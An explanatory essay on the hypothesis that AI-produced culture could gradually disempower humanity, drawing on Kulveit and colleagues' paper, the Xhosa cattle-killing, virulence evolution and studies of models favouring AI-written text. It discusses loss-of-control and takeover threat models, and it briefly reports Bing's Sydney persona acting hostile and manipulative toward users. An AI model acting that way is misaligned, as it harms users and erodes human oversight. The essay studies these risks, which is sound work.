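# The argument that AI-produced culture could gradually disempower humanity

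## What the argument claims and the ideas it rests on

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose control over its future to artificial intelligence (AI) without any AI system seizing power. Companies, governments and individuals would hand tasks to AI one at a time, each for an ordinary reason such as cost or convenience. After enough tasks had been handed over, people would have little influence over the economy, the state or culture. Culture here means the beliefs, values, practices, art and media that people acquire from others. Proponents argue that it has stayed roughly compatible with human interests because ideas could spread only through people, and that this constraint weakens as AI systems produce, rank and pass on more of what people read, watch and believe.

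### Six claims about three systems

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* sets out the hypothesis in full. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud circulated a first version in January 2025 and published another that July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The paper defends a position and reports no experiment.

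Much of the argument depends on an unusual use of the word "alignment". AI researchers normally call a model aligned if it pursues the aims its developers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole societies. In their usage, an economy, a culture or a state is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want or what is good for them. (They mostly write about human preferences, so they don't settle whether alignment means giving people what they want or what benefits them.) Every model could therefore be aligned in the usual sense, doing exactly what its user asked, while the culture the models jointly produced got steadily worse for users. Duvenaud pressed this point in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, where he put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. That figure is one author's judgment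 about the whole future and isn't based on a calculation about culture.

The paper's core claims are these:

- The economy, culture and the state currently serve human preferences tolerably well, though nothing guarantees that they will.
- Two things keep them that way: deliberate steering, such as voting and consumer choice, and the plain fact that these systems need human labor and thought in order to run.
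- If AI supplies the labor and thought instead, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
- Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
- The three systems shape one another, so trouble in one can aggravate trouble in the others.
- If the drift goes far enough, people permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, which the authors count as an existential catastrophe, on a par with extinction.

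The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Explicit control is deliberate steering, which in culture takes the form of criticism, education and moderation, as when a reviewer pans a film, a school picks its set texts or a platform removes a post. Nobody exercises implicit control on purpose. A newspaper that needs reporters cannot easily print what every reporter refuses to write, and a creed that ruins its followers ends up with few of them. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because no society has ever been without it.

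The two are also connected, because critics, teachers and moderators are workers whom AI could replace. A society might therefore keep all its formal means of steering culture but have few people using them.

### How culture evolves

The argument draws on the study of cultural evolution, which treats ideas and practices as things that change through variation, transmission and selection. Take a grandmother's recipe for lentil soup. Variation occurs when one grandchild adds cumin, another skips the soaking to save time, and a third misreads the quantity of salt. Transmission occurs when friends who like the soup ask for the recipe and copy it. Selection occurs when cooks keep making and sharing the versions that are tasty, cheap or quick, while the rest disappear. Fifty years later, most people cook a version that nobody designed. It spread because cooks kept copying it, even though it may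 contain too much salt.

Each version of the soup is a cultural variant (popularly, a "meme"), and anyone who holds it and can pass it on is a carrier. Anything that makes some variants spread or last more than others is a selection pressure. Boyd and Richerson (1996) point out that rats, pigeons, chimpanzees and octopuses, like humans, acquire behavior by social learning, so a habit present in one generation is more likely to appear in the next.

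People don't copy others at random, and their copying habits shape culture over time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that a tendency to imitate prestigious people can lead to runaway competition in displays of prestige, such as enormous mansions, the human counterpart of the peacock's tail. A tendency to conform keeps neighboring groups different from each other. According to the encyclopedia, people may also learn some kinds of content more readily than others, such as gossip about relationships or anything emotionally charged. Culture also changes faster when it passes between peers than when it passes from parent to child. This difference bears on AI because chatbots do not pass culture from parent to child and can reach people at any age.

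The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* warns that drawing parallels between cultural and biological evolution settles little, and that "culture", "transmission" and even "evolution" are hard to define exactly. A modest version of the analogy is enough here: some ideas spread more than others, for reasons that need not include being good for the people who hold them. Few people would deny this, but forecasting where culture will go also requires an account of which selection pressures are strong.

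### Where AI systems enter

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers start with a very large network of adjustable numbers and a huge collection of mostly human writing. They give the network a passage, have it predict the next fragment, and adjust the numbers to make the correct prediction slightly more likely. After a vast number of these steps, the model can continue almost any kind of text in almost any voice. Developers then train it further on sample conversations that show the behavior they want. They also have people, or other models working from written principles, compare answers and mark the better one. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, then shifts the model toward the kind of answer that scores well.

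Raters' scores reflect what they approve of when they read an answer, which may not be what serves them over years. One tuned model talks with millions of people, so a small bias it picked up in tuning appears in all those conversations. Some of its output ends up on the public internet, where developers collect text to train the next model. This is called the training feedback loop. Other AI systems rank the posts and videos people see. Platforms train these systems largely to predict what people will click or keep watching.

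AI can now play a part in every stage of a recipe's creation and spread. An AI assistant can invent a soup, a ranking system can determine who hears of it, and another assistant can recommend it to someone who asks what to cook, though people still eat the soup.

### The argument in five premises

1. Culture has so far stayed roughly compatible with human interests.
2. It has done so in large part because cultural variants depended on people to make them, choose among them and pass them on.
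3. AI systems are taking over a growing share of the making, choosing and passing on.
4. As that share grows, the selection pressures on culture track human interests less closely, and culture drifts away from what people want or what is good for them.
5. People will have trouble noticing this drift, and more trouble reversing it.

Conclusion: unless people act to prevent it, humanity could gradually and permanently lose its influence over culture.

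Premise 3 covers several kinds of replacement, and *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper that restates the case, lists three. AI can displace people as producers of stories, images and music, as the selectors who decide what reaches an audience, and as the conversation partners with whom others work out what they believe. Sahoo regards the loss of human conversation partners as the most profound of these. It also has the least precedent, because printing presses and recommendation algorithms changed what people read but could not hold a conversation with them.

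Cultural disempowerment could begin before AI fully replaces people. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real use of language models, distinguishes what can happen to a person within particular conversations from the lasting, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, then suggests how the two could be connected. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous AI agents. If those teams outperform people working alone, and if their work reflects human values less faithfully, then culturally important work can drift away from human values while people are still credited with it. Both conditions are empirical, and the second is much harder to check.

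The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is open to challenge. A culture made and distributed mostly by AI could still serve people, just as factory-made bread still feeds them. The argument therefore needs an account of what would pull the content away from human interests. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes AI as a partly invisible cultural force, which can shift a population's outlook without people recognizing the source. But it also stresses that human beings often direct these systems, and that a few corporations and states control the capital, computing power and data behind the best of them. If so, the near-term result might be that most people lose cultural influence to a small number of other people. That is a serious and older worry, but humanity as a whole would not yet have lost its influence.

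Sahoo gives the strongest reason for premise 5. People know when they have lost a job, but people whose values have shifted judge the shift by their new values and may find nothing wrong. Sahoo therefore calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing". This is a good point, but it also limits what its proponents can infer. If people would feel content under capture, their contentment is not evidence against capture, but it is not evidence for it either. Sahoo proposes measuring from outside, for instance by tracking the proportion of widely consumed works created primarily by people. That would test premise 3 but not premise 4. Premise 5 also claims that disempowerment is hard to reverse, which depends partly on the links between culture, the economy and the state.

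Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, and how bad the argument's conclusion would be depends on which kind is meant. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks while their own situation holds steady or improves. For example, AI might make most of the films, and the films might be better than ever. In absolute disempowerment, people can do less than they could before, and eventually perhaps too little to secure what they need. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had drawn nearly the same distinction for competing populations. One kind of agent can lose out by owning a shrinking fraction of a growing total, or by owning less and less until it dies out. He thought even the relative kind could amount to an existential catastrophe if the agents that came to dominate had no value, because of the wasted potential.

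*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful say in where civilization goes. The paper places human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both effective influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI does not by itself meet either condition. This prosperous future may be the most relevant case for culture, because people would have endless entertainment and no reason to object.

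### Earlier versions of the idea

The fear that selection might favor what people don't value is older than language models. Bostrom's 2002 paper included a scenario in which machine minds copy and modify themselves so fast that evolution speeds up enormously. Agents who spend some of their resources on "hobbies", his word for valuable activities that bring no competitive advantage, fall behind agents who don't. He suggested changing the selection pressures deliberately, for example by taxing the agents without hobbies, but he thought this would work only if a single body at the highest level could enforce it everywhere. His scenario involves selection among populations of minds, which the argument by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require, because ideas and institutions can undergo selection while the people stay the same.

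Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, brought the worry closer to culture. Trial and error can show how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but no amount of it can show whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning is very good at pursuing goals that can be measured quickly, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between our ability to persuade people and our ability to help them work out what is true, until people could no longer steer events by reasoning. He also doubted that there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

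The closest earlier idea to implicit control is the "production web" of Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI. In their story, companies adopt AI managers because the software helps. Competition then favors firms that automate fully and trade with other automated firms, since both choices save time. People cannot agree on when to slow down. Eventually the automated companies supply one another in a closed loop, which leaves them no reason to look after people as either producers or consumers. If the companies produced stories and opinions instead of steel and freight, the result would be close to premises 3 and 4. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a mining company can sell to a robot factory, while it is less clear what it would mean for culture to have no human audience.

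Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks, which are abrupt, large-scale events, from accumulative ones. Accumulative risks build up through smaller disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Gradual disempowerment belongs with the accumulative kind but needs no trigger or collapse. The phrase was in use by February 2024, when Eisenpress (2024) published *Gradual AI Disempowerment* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI.

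The idea had reached general news by October 19, 2026, when Shaun Raviv reported on it in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. One researcher quoted there called it "a civilization-scale problem". Academic critics had also responded by then. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument about culture doesn't require superintelligence, but it does require progress to continue at least until AI can fill most cultural roles as cheaply and as well as people do.

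### Where the positions part

Defenders of the argument accept all five premises. Some also hold that a system that handles words better than people do could reshape laws, money, religions and reputations through language alone, without a body or an army, because these all consist largely of words. If they are right, premise 3 could come true sooner than the economic version of the argument suggests.

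Three replies challenge them at different points. One is that although AI will make and rank most of what circulates, people will still choose what they consume, so human preferences will remain the selection pressure that matters. This contradicts premise 4, and the disagreement is over whether people's choices still express their interests once AI has helped form their tastes.

Another reply is that premise 1 is false because human culture never reliably served the people who lived in it. It produced foot-binding and wars of religion without AI. This could mean that there is little alignment to lose, or that culture was already drifting away from people's interests and AI will speed up the drift.

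The remaining reply accepts that the change would happen but disputes that it would be a loss. Most people today are glad not to hold the values of 1700, and their descendants may feel the same about today's. The most extreme version of this position is successionism, the view that AI systems are humanity's rightful heirs. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the Kulveit paper, raises the more cautious option of accepting that people will lose control and trying to arrange a good outcome anyway. It rates the chances of this as poor, especially if the loss of control is unintentional.

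Settling some of these disputes requires evidence as well as argument. It matters whether ideas that began with AI already spread from person to person, whether people have started to accept AI judgments without checking them, and whether anyone could trace a change in a population's values to AI when so much else is changing those values. The hardest question is whether a society could reverse such a change, because a society that can still do so has not been disempowered in the sense that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

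## The case that culture's need for people limits the harm it can do

Until recently, an idea could last only if people remembered it, gave it their attention and lived long enough to pass it on. The central argument for cultural disempowerment starts from this dependence on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the argument in the first version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Kulveit (2026) retells it more vividly in an essay, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. It gives a reason why culture might get worse for people once AI carries more of it, and the step from premise 3 to premise 4 depends on such a reason.

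### The argument step by step

Some ideas spread because they help the people who hold them, as a good recipe or a fair way of settling disputes does. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion, much as a parasite lives off its host. Kulveit and colleagues argue that both kinds needed people, and that this had two effects. Helpful ideas gained an advantage, because flourishing communities had more members to pass them on. Harmful ideas could do only so much damage, because a community that an idea had ruined tended to lose out to its neighbors, and the idea usually disappeared with it. This bound on harm is the survival limit, which Kulveit's essay calls "the floor". (How strong such competition between groups ever was is a separate question, and the reply that human culture never reliably served human interests turns on it.)

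People also limit culture in less drastic ways. Kulveit points out that no cake recipe is millions of words long, uses the mathematics of quantum field theory or kills the cook.

AI systems can now spread recipes too. In May 2024 Google's AI began telling people to add glue to pizza sauce if the cheese slid off, advice that came from an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it. Soon, according to Kulveit, AI systems were citing the journalist's article when they recommended an eighth of a cup of glue. People took part in this loop, but the recipe's continued spread didn't depend on any cooks liking the result.

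An idea that AI can carry need not disappear along with the people it harms. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the limit on how much harm an ideology can do would rise. They don't claim that the old limit was a good one. For instance, it did little to protect outsiders. Kulveit observes that the worst ideologies to have lasted mostly harmed other groups, so their own carriers survived.

So far this shows only that worse ideas could last. Most of the disagreement is about whether they would also spread better than harmless ones.

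### The Xhosa cattle-killing of 1856–57

Kulveit's main example is the Xhosa cattle-killing, in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa. In April 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse began to prophesy that the dead would rise, bringing new, healthy herds, if the Xhosa killed all their cattle, destroyed their corn and stopped planting. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) estimates that about 85% of Xhosa men obeyed over the next thirteen months. They slaughtered some 400,000 cattle. About 40,000 people starved to death, and at least 40,000 more left home to look for food. Almost all the remaining Xhosa land went to white settlers or to black clients of the Cape government. Kulveit gives the same figures for the cattle and the deaths, and concludes that nobody holds the belief today because it destroyed the community that held it.

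The prophecy reached a society already weakened by disease and war. Lungsickness, a European cattle disease, had arrived by ship in 1853 and killed over 100,000 Xhosa cattle. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500. The Xhosa had also just lost a war in which British troops burned their crops and seized their herds. In an earlier article, *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, Peires (1986) calls lungsickness a necessary cause of the movement. The disease never reached Chief Anta's herds, and his was the only chiefdom that refused entirely to take part. But lungsickness wasn't sufficient, because the neighboring Mfengu, who were allied with the Cape Colony, reported losses of 90% and more, and hardly any of them killed their cattle.

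In an interview for eNCA's *Colonial narratives*, the historian JJ Klaas argues that people killed their animals to halt the disease and not solely because of a prophecy. This has some support, since according to one contemporary report the Xhosa king at first slaughtered only the herds that showed signs of infection. But disease control can't explain why people destroyed their corn. The prophecy probably did a great deal of damage, but it's hard to say how far it would have spread among people who weren't already losing everything.

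The survival limit also took effect very late. Nongqawuse set the resurrection for mid-August 1856. The movement survived that failure and three more, in November, January and February, before it collapsed in May 1857. She and her uncle blamed each failure on the minority, perhaps 15%, who had kept their cattle, saying the new herds could not rise until all the old cattle were dead. Each failure increased the pressure on the doubters, almost to the point of civil war. Peires records that some of the doubters came out of it well off and invested in plows, wagons and oxen.

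This is selection more or less as Kulveit describes it, because the idea ruined the people who held it but not those who didn't. But selection did not help the believers who starved, and it worked only because some people had refused to go along with the idea. If a harmful idea reached everyone, or took a century to do its damage, there might be no unharmed group left to show what had gone wrong.

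Kulveit's claim that the belief died out needs correcting. Between 1816 and 1819, a prophet named Nxele told the Xhosa to slaughter all their red cattle and destroy their stored corn, promising that ancestors and new herds would rise from the dead. The prophecy failed, and he drowned trying to escape from prison on Robben Island. In 1856, many Xhosa still expected him to return. So a version of the idea had already failed once and came back a generation later in a more destructive form. Peires also found that hope for a redeemer, the Broad-Chested One, outlasted the catastrophe and remained powerful well into the twentieth century.

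The order to kill the herds, the part of the belief that ruined people, disappeared, while the part they could live with survived. In a way, that would be a better example for Kulveit than the one in the essay.

But people may have dropped this prophecy because they had watched it fail five times, whether or not it had harmed them. Events can prove a dated prophecy false, and spreading one through AI wouldn't remove that check unless AI also changed what people believed about the failure.

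### Why deadly diseases can spread badly

Kulveit explains the survival limit by comparison with disease. For much of the twentieth century biologists expected germs to evolve toward harmlessness, on the grounds that a dead host infects nobody. The later theory is less comforting. A germ that multiplies faster inside its host tends to infect more people per day, but it also makes the host sicker. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in a review called *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, give the standard expression for how many new infections each infected host causes:

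R₀ = βS / (μ + ν + γ)

Here βS is the rate at which one infected host infects others. The terms in the denominator are the rates at which infections end through ordinary death (μ), death from the disease (ν) and recovery (γ). The mildest strain would always win if extra harm brought the germ no benefit. But if more harmful strains also spread faster, with diminishing returns, R₀ peaks at an intermediate level of harm. The theory therefore predicts that very deadly strains will lose to milder ones, but the winning strains can still cause a good deal of suffering.

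The textbook case is the myxoma virus, which Australians used to control rabbits. Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, report that it at first killed nearly every rabbit it infected, then became less lethal on average, although very lethal strains still circulate.

Kulveit's examples are COVID and Ebola, and neither fits well. People with COVID mostly pass the virus on before they become severely ill, so their deaths do little to reduce its spread, and people can catch Ebola from corpses. The evidence for the trade-off in general is also weak. Kun and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the link between transmission and harm was based on nine studies and wasn't statistically significant. Cressler and colleagues call direct demonstrations "surprisingly uncommon", though they think this may be because the experiments are hard to do.

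I think the COVID case matters more for culture than Kulveit's use of it suggests, because many harmful ideas work the same way.

A habit that ruins people's health at seventy has had fifty years to spread by then, so culture's need for living people does almost nothing to stop it.

### What a second kind of carrier changes

The trade-off fails if a germ can also live in hosts it doesn't kill. *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with experiments on Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens. The vaccine keeps birds alive but doesn't stop them catching or shedding the virus. The researchers infected groups of ten chickens with very lethal strains and housed each group with ten healthy, unvaccinated birds. When the infected chickens were unvaccinated, they all died within ten days, before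 shedding much virus, and none of their companions caught it. When the infected chickens were vaccinated, they lived for thirty days or more, and all of their companions became infected and died.

In another experiment, vaccinated birds infected with the most lethal strains shed more virus in total than vaccinated birds infected with the mildest strain. Vaccination therefore kept the lethal strains in circulation and gave them an advantage over the mildest one.

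In Kulveit's analogy, AI systems are like the vaccinated birds and people are like their companions. The chicken study by Read and colleagues didn't show that vaccination had caused the lethal strains to evolve in the first place. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, re-examined the theory behind the study and found that the theory depended heavily on one form of the trade-off.

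Writing may have already removed the survival limit, since a book can outlive everyone who believed it. Some germs similarly survive for long periods outside any host, and most models predict that they will evolve to be more harmful, though the evidence is mixed. But Cressler and colleagues warn that these predictions may not hold for a parasite that can also grow outside its host. The outcome then depends on whether the traits that help it grow outside also make it more harmful inside. In one experiment, adapting to predators in the environment made a parasite less harmful to its hosts, while in another, starvation in the environment made a parasite more harmful.

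An idea in a book is like a dormant spore, but when an AI system rewrites an idea and argues for it, the idea is more like a pathogen growing outside its host. If so, we can't tell from biology whether ideas carried by AI would be worse for people. That depends on whether the traits that help an idea succeed among AI systems also make it harmful to humans.

The protection could also weaken gradually. According to *The ghost of hosts past*, a paper on parasites whose hosts go extinct, a parasite that can't adjust its level of harm to each host will evolve a compromise level that depends on how much each host contributes to transmission. If culture behaved similarly, human welfare would count for less as AI transmitted a larger share of it.

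### A worked example

A small model makes it easier to separate what the argument establishes from what it doesn't. The numbers are illustrative and don't estimate anything. Let R be the number of new human carriers that each carrier of an idea produces before dropping it:

R = b / (m + v) + A

Here b is the rate at which a carrier passes the idea on, m is the rate at which carriers drop out for ordinary reasons such as boredom, and v is the rate at which they drop out because the idea has harmed them. A is the number of extra recruits through AI for each carrier. An idea spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose b is 0.3 and m is 0.1.

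| | Harmless idea (v = 0) | Harmful idea (v = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| No recruits through AI (A = 0) | 3 | 0.6 |
| AI recruits equally for both (A = 1.5) | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Harm raises AI recruitment (A = 1.5 for the harmless idea, 5 for the harmful one) | 4.5 | 5.6 |

Without AI, the harmful idea dies out. The survival limit without AI is v = 0.2, the level of harm at which R is exactly 1. If AI adds half a recruit per carrier, the limit rises to v = 0.5. Once AI adds a full recruit per carrier, there is no limit, because no amount of harm can bring R down to 1.

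The middle row corresponds to Kulveit's comparison with a germ in a second host. The harmful idea now survives, but the harmless one still spreads more than twice as well. If the two compete for the same people, the harmless idea should win.

The bottom row is different because the harm itself funds more copying. For example, a movement's members might hand over their savings to run AI agents that recruit for it. The members are worse off and drop out sooner, but the agents more than replace them. For this to work, the harm has to bring in at least 2.4 extra recruits per carrier, which is the number lost because it drives people away.

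The model treats A as fixed, but an idea that killed its believers would eventually run out of people to recruit, and after that only copying between AI systems could keep it going. The model also treats b as fixed, although harm and zeal often go together. If a creed exhausts its members (v = 0.1) but makes them recruit much harder (b = 0.7), R is 3.5 with no AI at all, higher than the harmless idea's 3. Some harmful ideas could therefore always have had an advantage in human culture, and AI would mainly change how much harm is favored.

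### Would such a culture be hostile or merely indifferent?

When Kulveit posted the essay online, one commenter asked why a culture that no longer needed people would be incompatible with their survival "rather than merely indifferent". There is nothing to gain from killing people just because their brains have become unnecessary. The middle row of the table supports this objection, because taking away the survival limit stops selection from removing harmful ideas but doesn't make selection favor them.

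However, a culture that is indifferent to people can still harm them. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination*, a paper on malaria, describes the view that some severe disease is a mistake that happens when a pathogen infects a host it isn't adapted to. The host dies even though the damage doesn't benefit the pathogen.

Whether selection stays neutral toward harm to people may also depend on how people and AI systems affect each other. Evensen, White and Boots (2024), in *Multispecies interactions and the community context of the evolution of virulence*, modeled a parasite that infects two kinds of host. If the parasite did equally well in both, the relationship between the hosts did not affect how harmful it became. If it did better in one, competition between the hosts generally made it more harmful, and mutual benefit made it less so.

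By analogy, harmful ideas would do better where people and AI systems compete for electricity, land and money. They would do worse where AI systems need people to build chips and repair data centers, because an idea that ruined those people would also damage the AI systems that carry it. AI still depends on people in these ways, so the objection is stronger today than it would be if machines ran their own supply chains. The analogy is loose, though, because nobody has tested whether ideas behave like the parasites in the model.

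The essay and its critic disagree less than they seem to. Kulveit doesn't expect mass self-destruction like the Xhosa's, and thinks the likelier danger is ideas that persuade people to put resources into spreading them through AI (the bottom row of the table). The two mainly disagree about how common that would be. Another commenter thought that the ideas that spread best among language models might just be the ones that models readily repeat, however strange, with no tendency to win resources for anyone. A third suggested that followers of spiral personas, mystical AI characters that users pass on to others, might already be an example of what Kulveit fears.

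### Does the argument prove too much?

A different objection in the same thread concerns the Xhosa, who now number between 9.2 and 9.6 million and are South Africa's second-largest ethnic group. Most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa people to carry them. The commenter argued that if Kulveit's reasoning were sound, those ideas should have evolved to be as incompatible as possible with Xhosa survival, and they obviously haven't.

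Other people's need for food gave the Xhosa some accidental protection. A belief that food is unnecessary would kill its carriers in London as surely as in the Eastern Cape, so it couldn't spread far in either place. AI systems don't eat, so the spread of an idea among them would not be limited in this way, even if the idea were harmful to people.

The accidental protection fails for ideas that hurt only the Xhosa. For example, settlers who believed they were entitled to Xhosa land gained from acting on that belief, and the damage to the Xhosa did nothing to stop the belief from spreading among settlers. Even so, the Xhosa survived and their numbers grew. One reason may be that the colony could use their labor. Peires notes that 29,142 Xhosa had registered for labor in the Cape Colony by the end of 1857. People whose labor AI had replaced couldn't count on the same protection.

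The objection therefore defeats any claim that ideas will tend to wipe out a group they don't need. It is much weaker against the claim that the group will lose its influence, as the Xhosa did in the 1850s. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the states around them.

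Social media is a more recent test. A commenter pointed out that platforms already spread ideas whether or not the people who believe them are sane or powerful, and thought it most plausible that the results, however bad, are not an existential threat. The commenter expected mild versions of Kulveit's problem and put the chance of an existential version at perhaps 10%, provided that people had trustworthy AI advisers. The comparison is fair, but it tests only part of the argument, because people have still written most of the posts on social media and had to find them worth sharing.

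### What could go wrong

One reader complained that writing on gradual disempowerment is too abstract and asked for concrete examples. Kulveit replied with six:

- People come to believe that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and give them resources.
- People agree to upload their minds to computers, with unclear consequences.
- People decide that they must "merge with AI", in a way that leaves them little more than puppets.
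- People plug themselves into machines that produce constant pleasure and stop caring about the outside world.
- A culture shaped by AI gradually restricts human autonomy in the name of preventing harm.
- Ideologies that claim to have solved morality ask people to sacrifice resources for fairly random ends.

The survival limit restrains some harmful ideas more than others. In a purely human culture, a movement whose members all retreated into pleasure machines would soon have nobody left to recruit for it, and the same goes for uploading if uploaded minds don't count as people. AI carriers could keep both ideas spreading. But movements that restrict believers' autonomy or demand sacrifices leave them alive and able to preach, and human movements have done both for centuries. The survival limit was never much protection against these practices, though AI might add reach, persuasive skill or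 a way to use the sacrifices to spread the ideas further.

Elections might not prevent any of the six. Kulveit remarks that if the Xhosa had held a vote, they would have voted to kill the cattle, which is hard to dispute because about 85% of the men did kill theirs. Votes and money protect people only to the extent that people judge well how to use them. The objectors' strongest point is that the most worrying cases require harm and AI copying to reinforce each other, and the survival limit alone gives no reason to expect this.

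## What could push culture toward what AI systems favor

If the survival limit weakened, harmful ideas could last longer, but they wouldn't necessarily outcompete harmless ones. For culture to move in a particular direction, something has to give some ideas an advantage over others. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI will give an advantage to ideas that AI systems can easily understand, can easily pass on, or benefit from. The companies that own these systems also have commercial aims of their own. "What AI favors" can therefore mean three things:

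- what models reproduce easily, whether or not anybody gains from it
- what the owners of AI systems reward because it brings in users or money
- what would benefit AI systems themselves, for instance by getting them more computing power or more authority

None of these pressures requires a model to want anything. They can also conflict, since a company may try to suppress something its model reproduces easily. The evidence is strongest that culture shifts toward what models reproduce easily and weakest that it shifts toward what benefits AI systems, although the most frightening scenarios depend on AI systems gaining resources.

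### What models reproduce easily

The advice to put glue on pizza is a small example. In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit attributes its spread to AI training data, but a system that cites a journalist's article about it may have found the article by searching the web while answering. A loop that runs through search ends when someone takes the page down or changes how the system ranks pages, whereas advice learned in training stays in the model until the developer trains it out.

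The Sydney character is a better candidate for a loop that runs through training. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat met a chatbot that called itself Sydney and was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile or manipulative. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and this text became available for training later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting are now enough to make Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behave like Sydney.

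People helped spread Sydney by provoking the character and sharing the results because they found them fascinating. Sahoo's description of Sydney as a strain of culture that spread through "the AI training loop itself" and not through humans is therefore an overstatement. Models can also imitate Sherlock Holmes, and nobody seems to have checked whether Sydney is easier to bring out than a character invented by humans that got as much press coverage. Still, the case suggests that a pattern can pass from one company's model to another's without either company intending it. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies now usually modify their public models to keep Sydney from emerging.

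### A shared taste for AI-written text

AI systems can also shape culture by choosing between things that already exist, as when an assistant recommends a product or a paper. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether such choices favor model-written text. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen 2.5) wrote their own descriptions of the same items, then chose between the human and AI versions. Some models tend to pick whatever comes first, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

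AI text might simply be better, so the researchers also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written what. The results for text by the two OpenAI models were:

| Item | Writer of the AI version | Models chose the AI version | People chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
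| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap for products is very large. The gaps for papers and films are smaller and might not persist with more judges, because the human judges were 13 research assistants, with only six for each kind of item. The film test is also weaker because the models wrote their plot summaries from just the title and year, so the two versions could differ in content as well as style.

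Yu (2025) pointed out in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that nobody had told the models which text came from an AI, so the models may have been responding to style rather than authorship. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accept that this is possible in *Reply to Yu et al* and compare it to a halo effect, in which typical AI prose makes the product itself look better. They argue that the harm to human writers is the same either way. A bias toward style is enough for the argument about culture, since models would still more often recommend ideas written in that style.

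A follow-up asked whether each model favors its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed 21,828 of the original choices. He took how often models picked the AI version when they had written it themselves, and subtracted how often they picked it when another model had. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may well be zero. By contrast, every one of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he declares this as a competing interest. His numbers come from the original study's public data.)

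This makes the finding more important for culture, because a taste that all the models share would push everything they select in the same direction. If each model favored its own prose, the effects of rival models would partly cancel out.

One possible explanation is familiarity. Żatuchin cites research in which models acting as judges gave higher scores to text that they found predictable, no matter who wrote it. If that happened here, the models chose the kind of text they would most easily have produced themselves.

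All five models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, but Żatuchin cites more recent work on AI search engines, which found that Gemini, GPT and Claude share 79% to 84% of their preferences about web content. This is consistent with a shared taste, though those preferences cover much more than whether an AI wrote the page.

### What survives when models copy models

AI systems also change what they pass on. To study how people do this, psychologists have long used a version of the telephone game, in which each person retells a story to the next and researchers record what is left at the end. Several groups have now run it with language models.

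The earliest of these studies, *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023), found that a model favored the same kinds of content as people. The study took material from five earlier experiments on people and had ChatGPT-3 summarize it, then summarize its own summary, for three rounds in most cases. Details that fit gender stereotypes survived better than those that didn't, such as a wife cooking for a dinner party rather than going out for drinks. Gossip and bad news also survived better than other material. In a report on a running shoe, the model kept a warning about sprained ankles and dropped the news that the fabric might smell. Most of the change happened in the first summary. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think the model picked up these biases from human writing.

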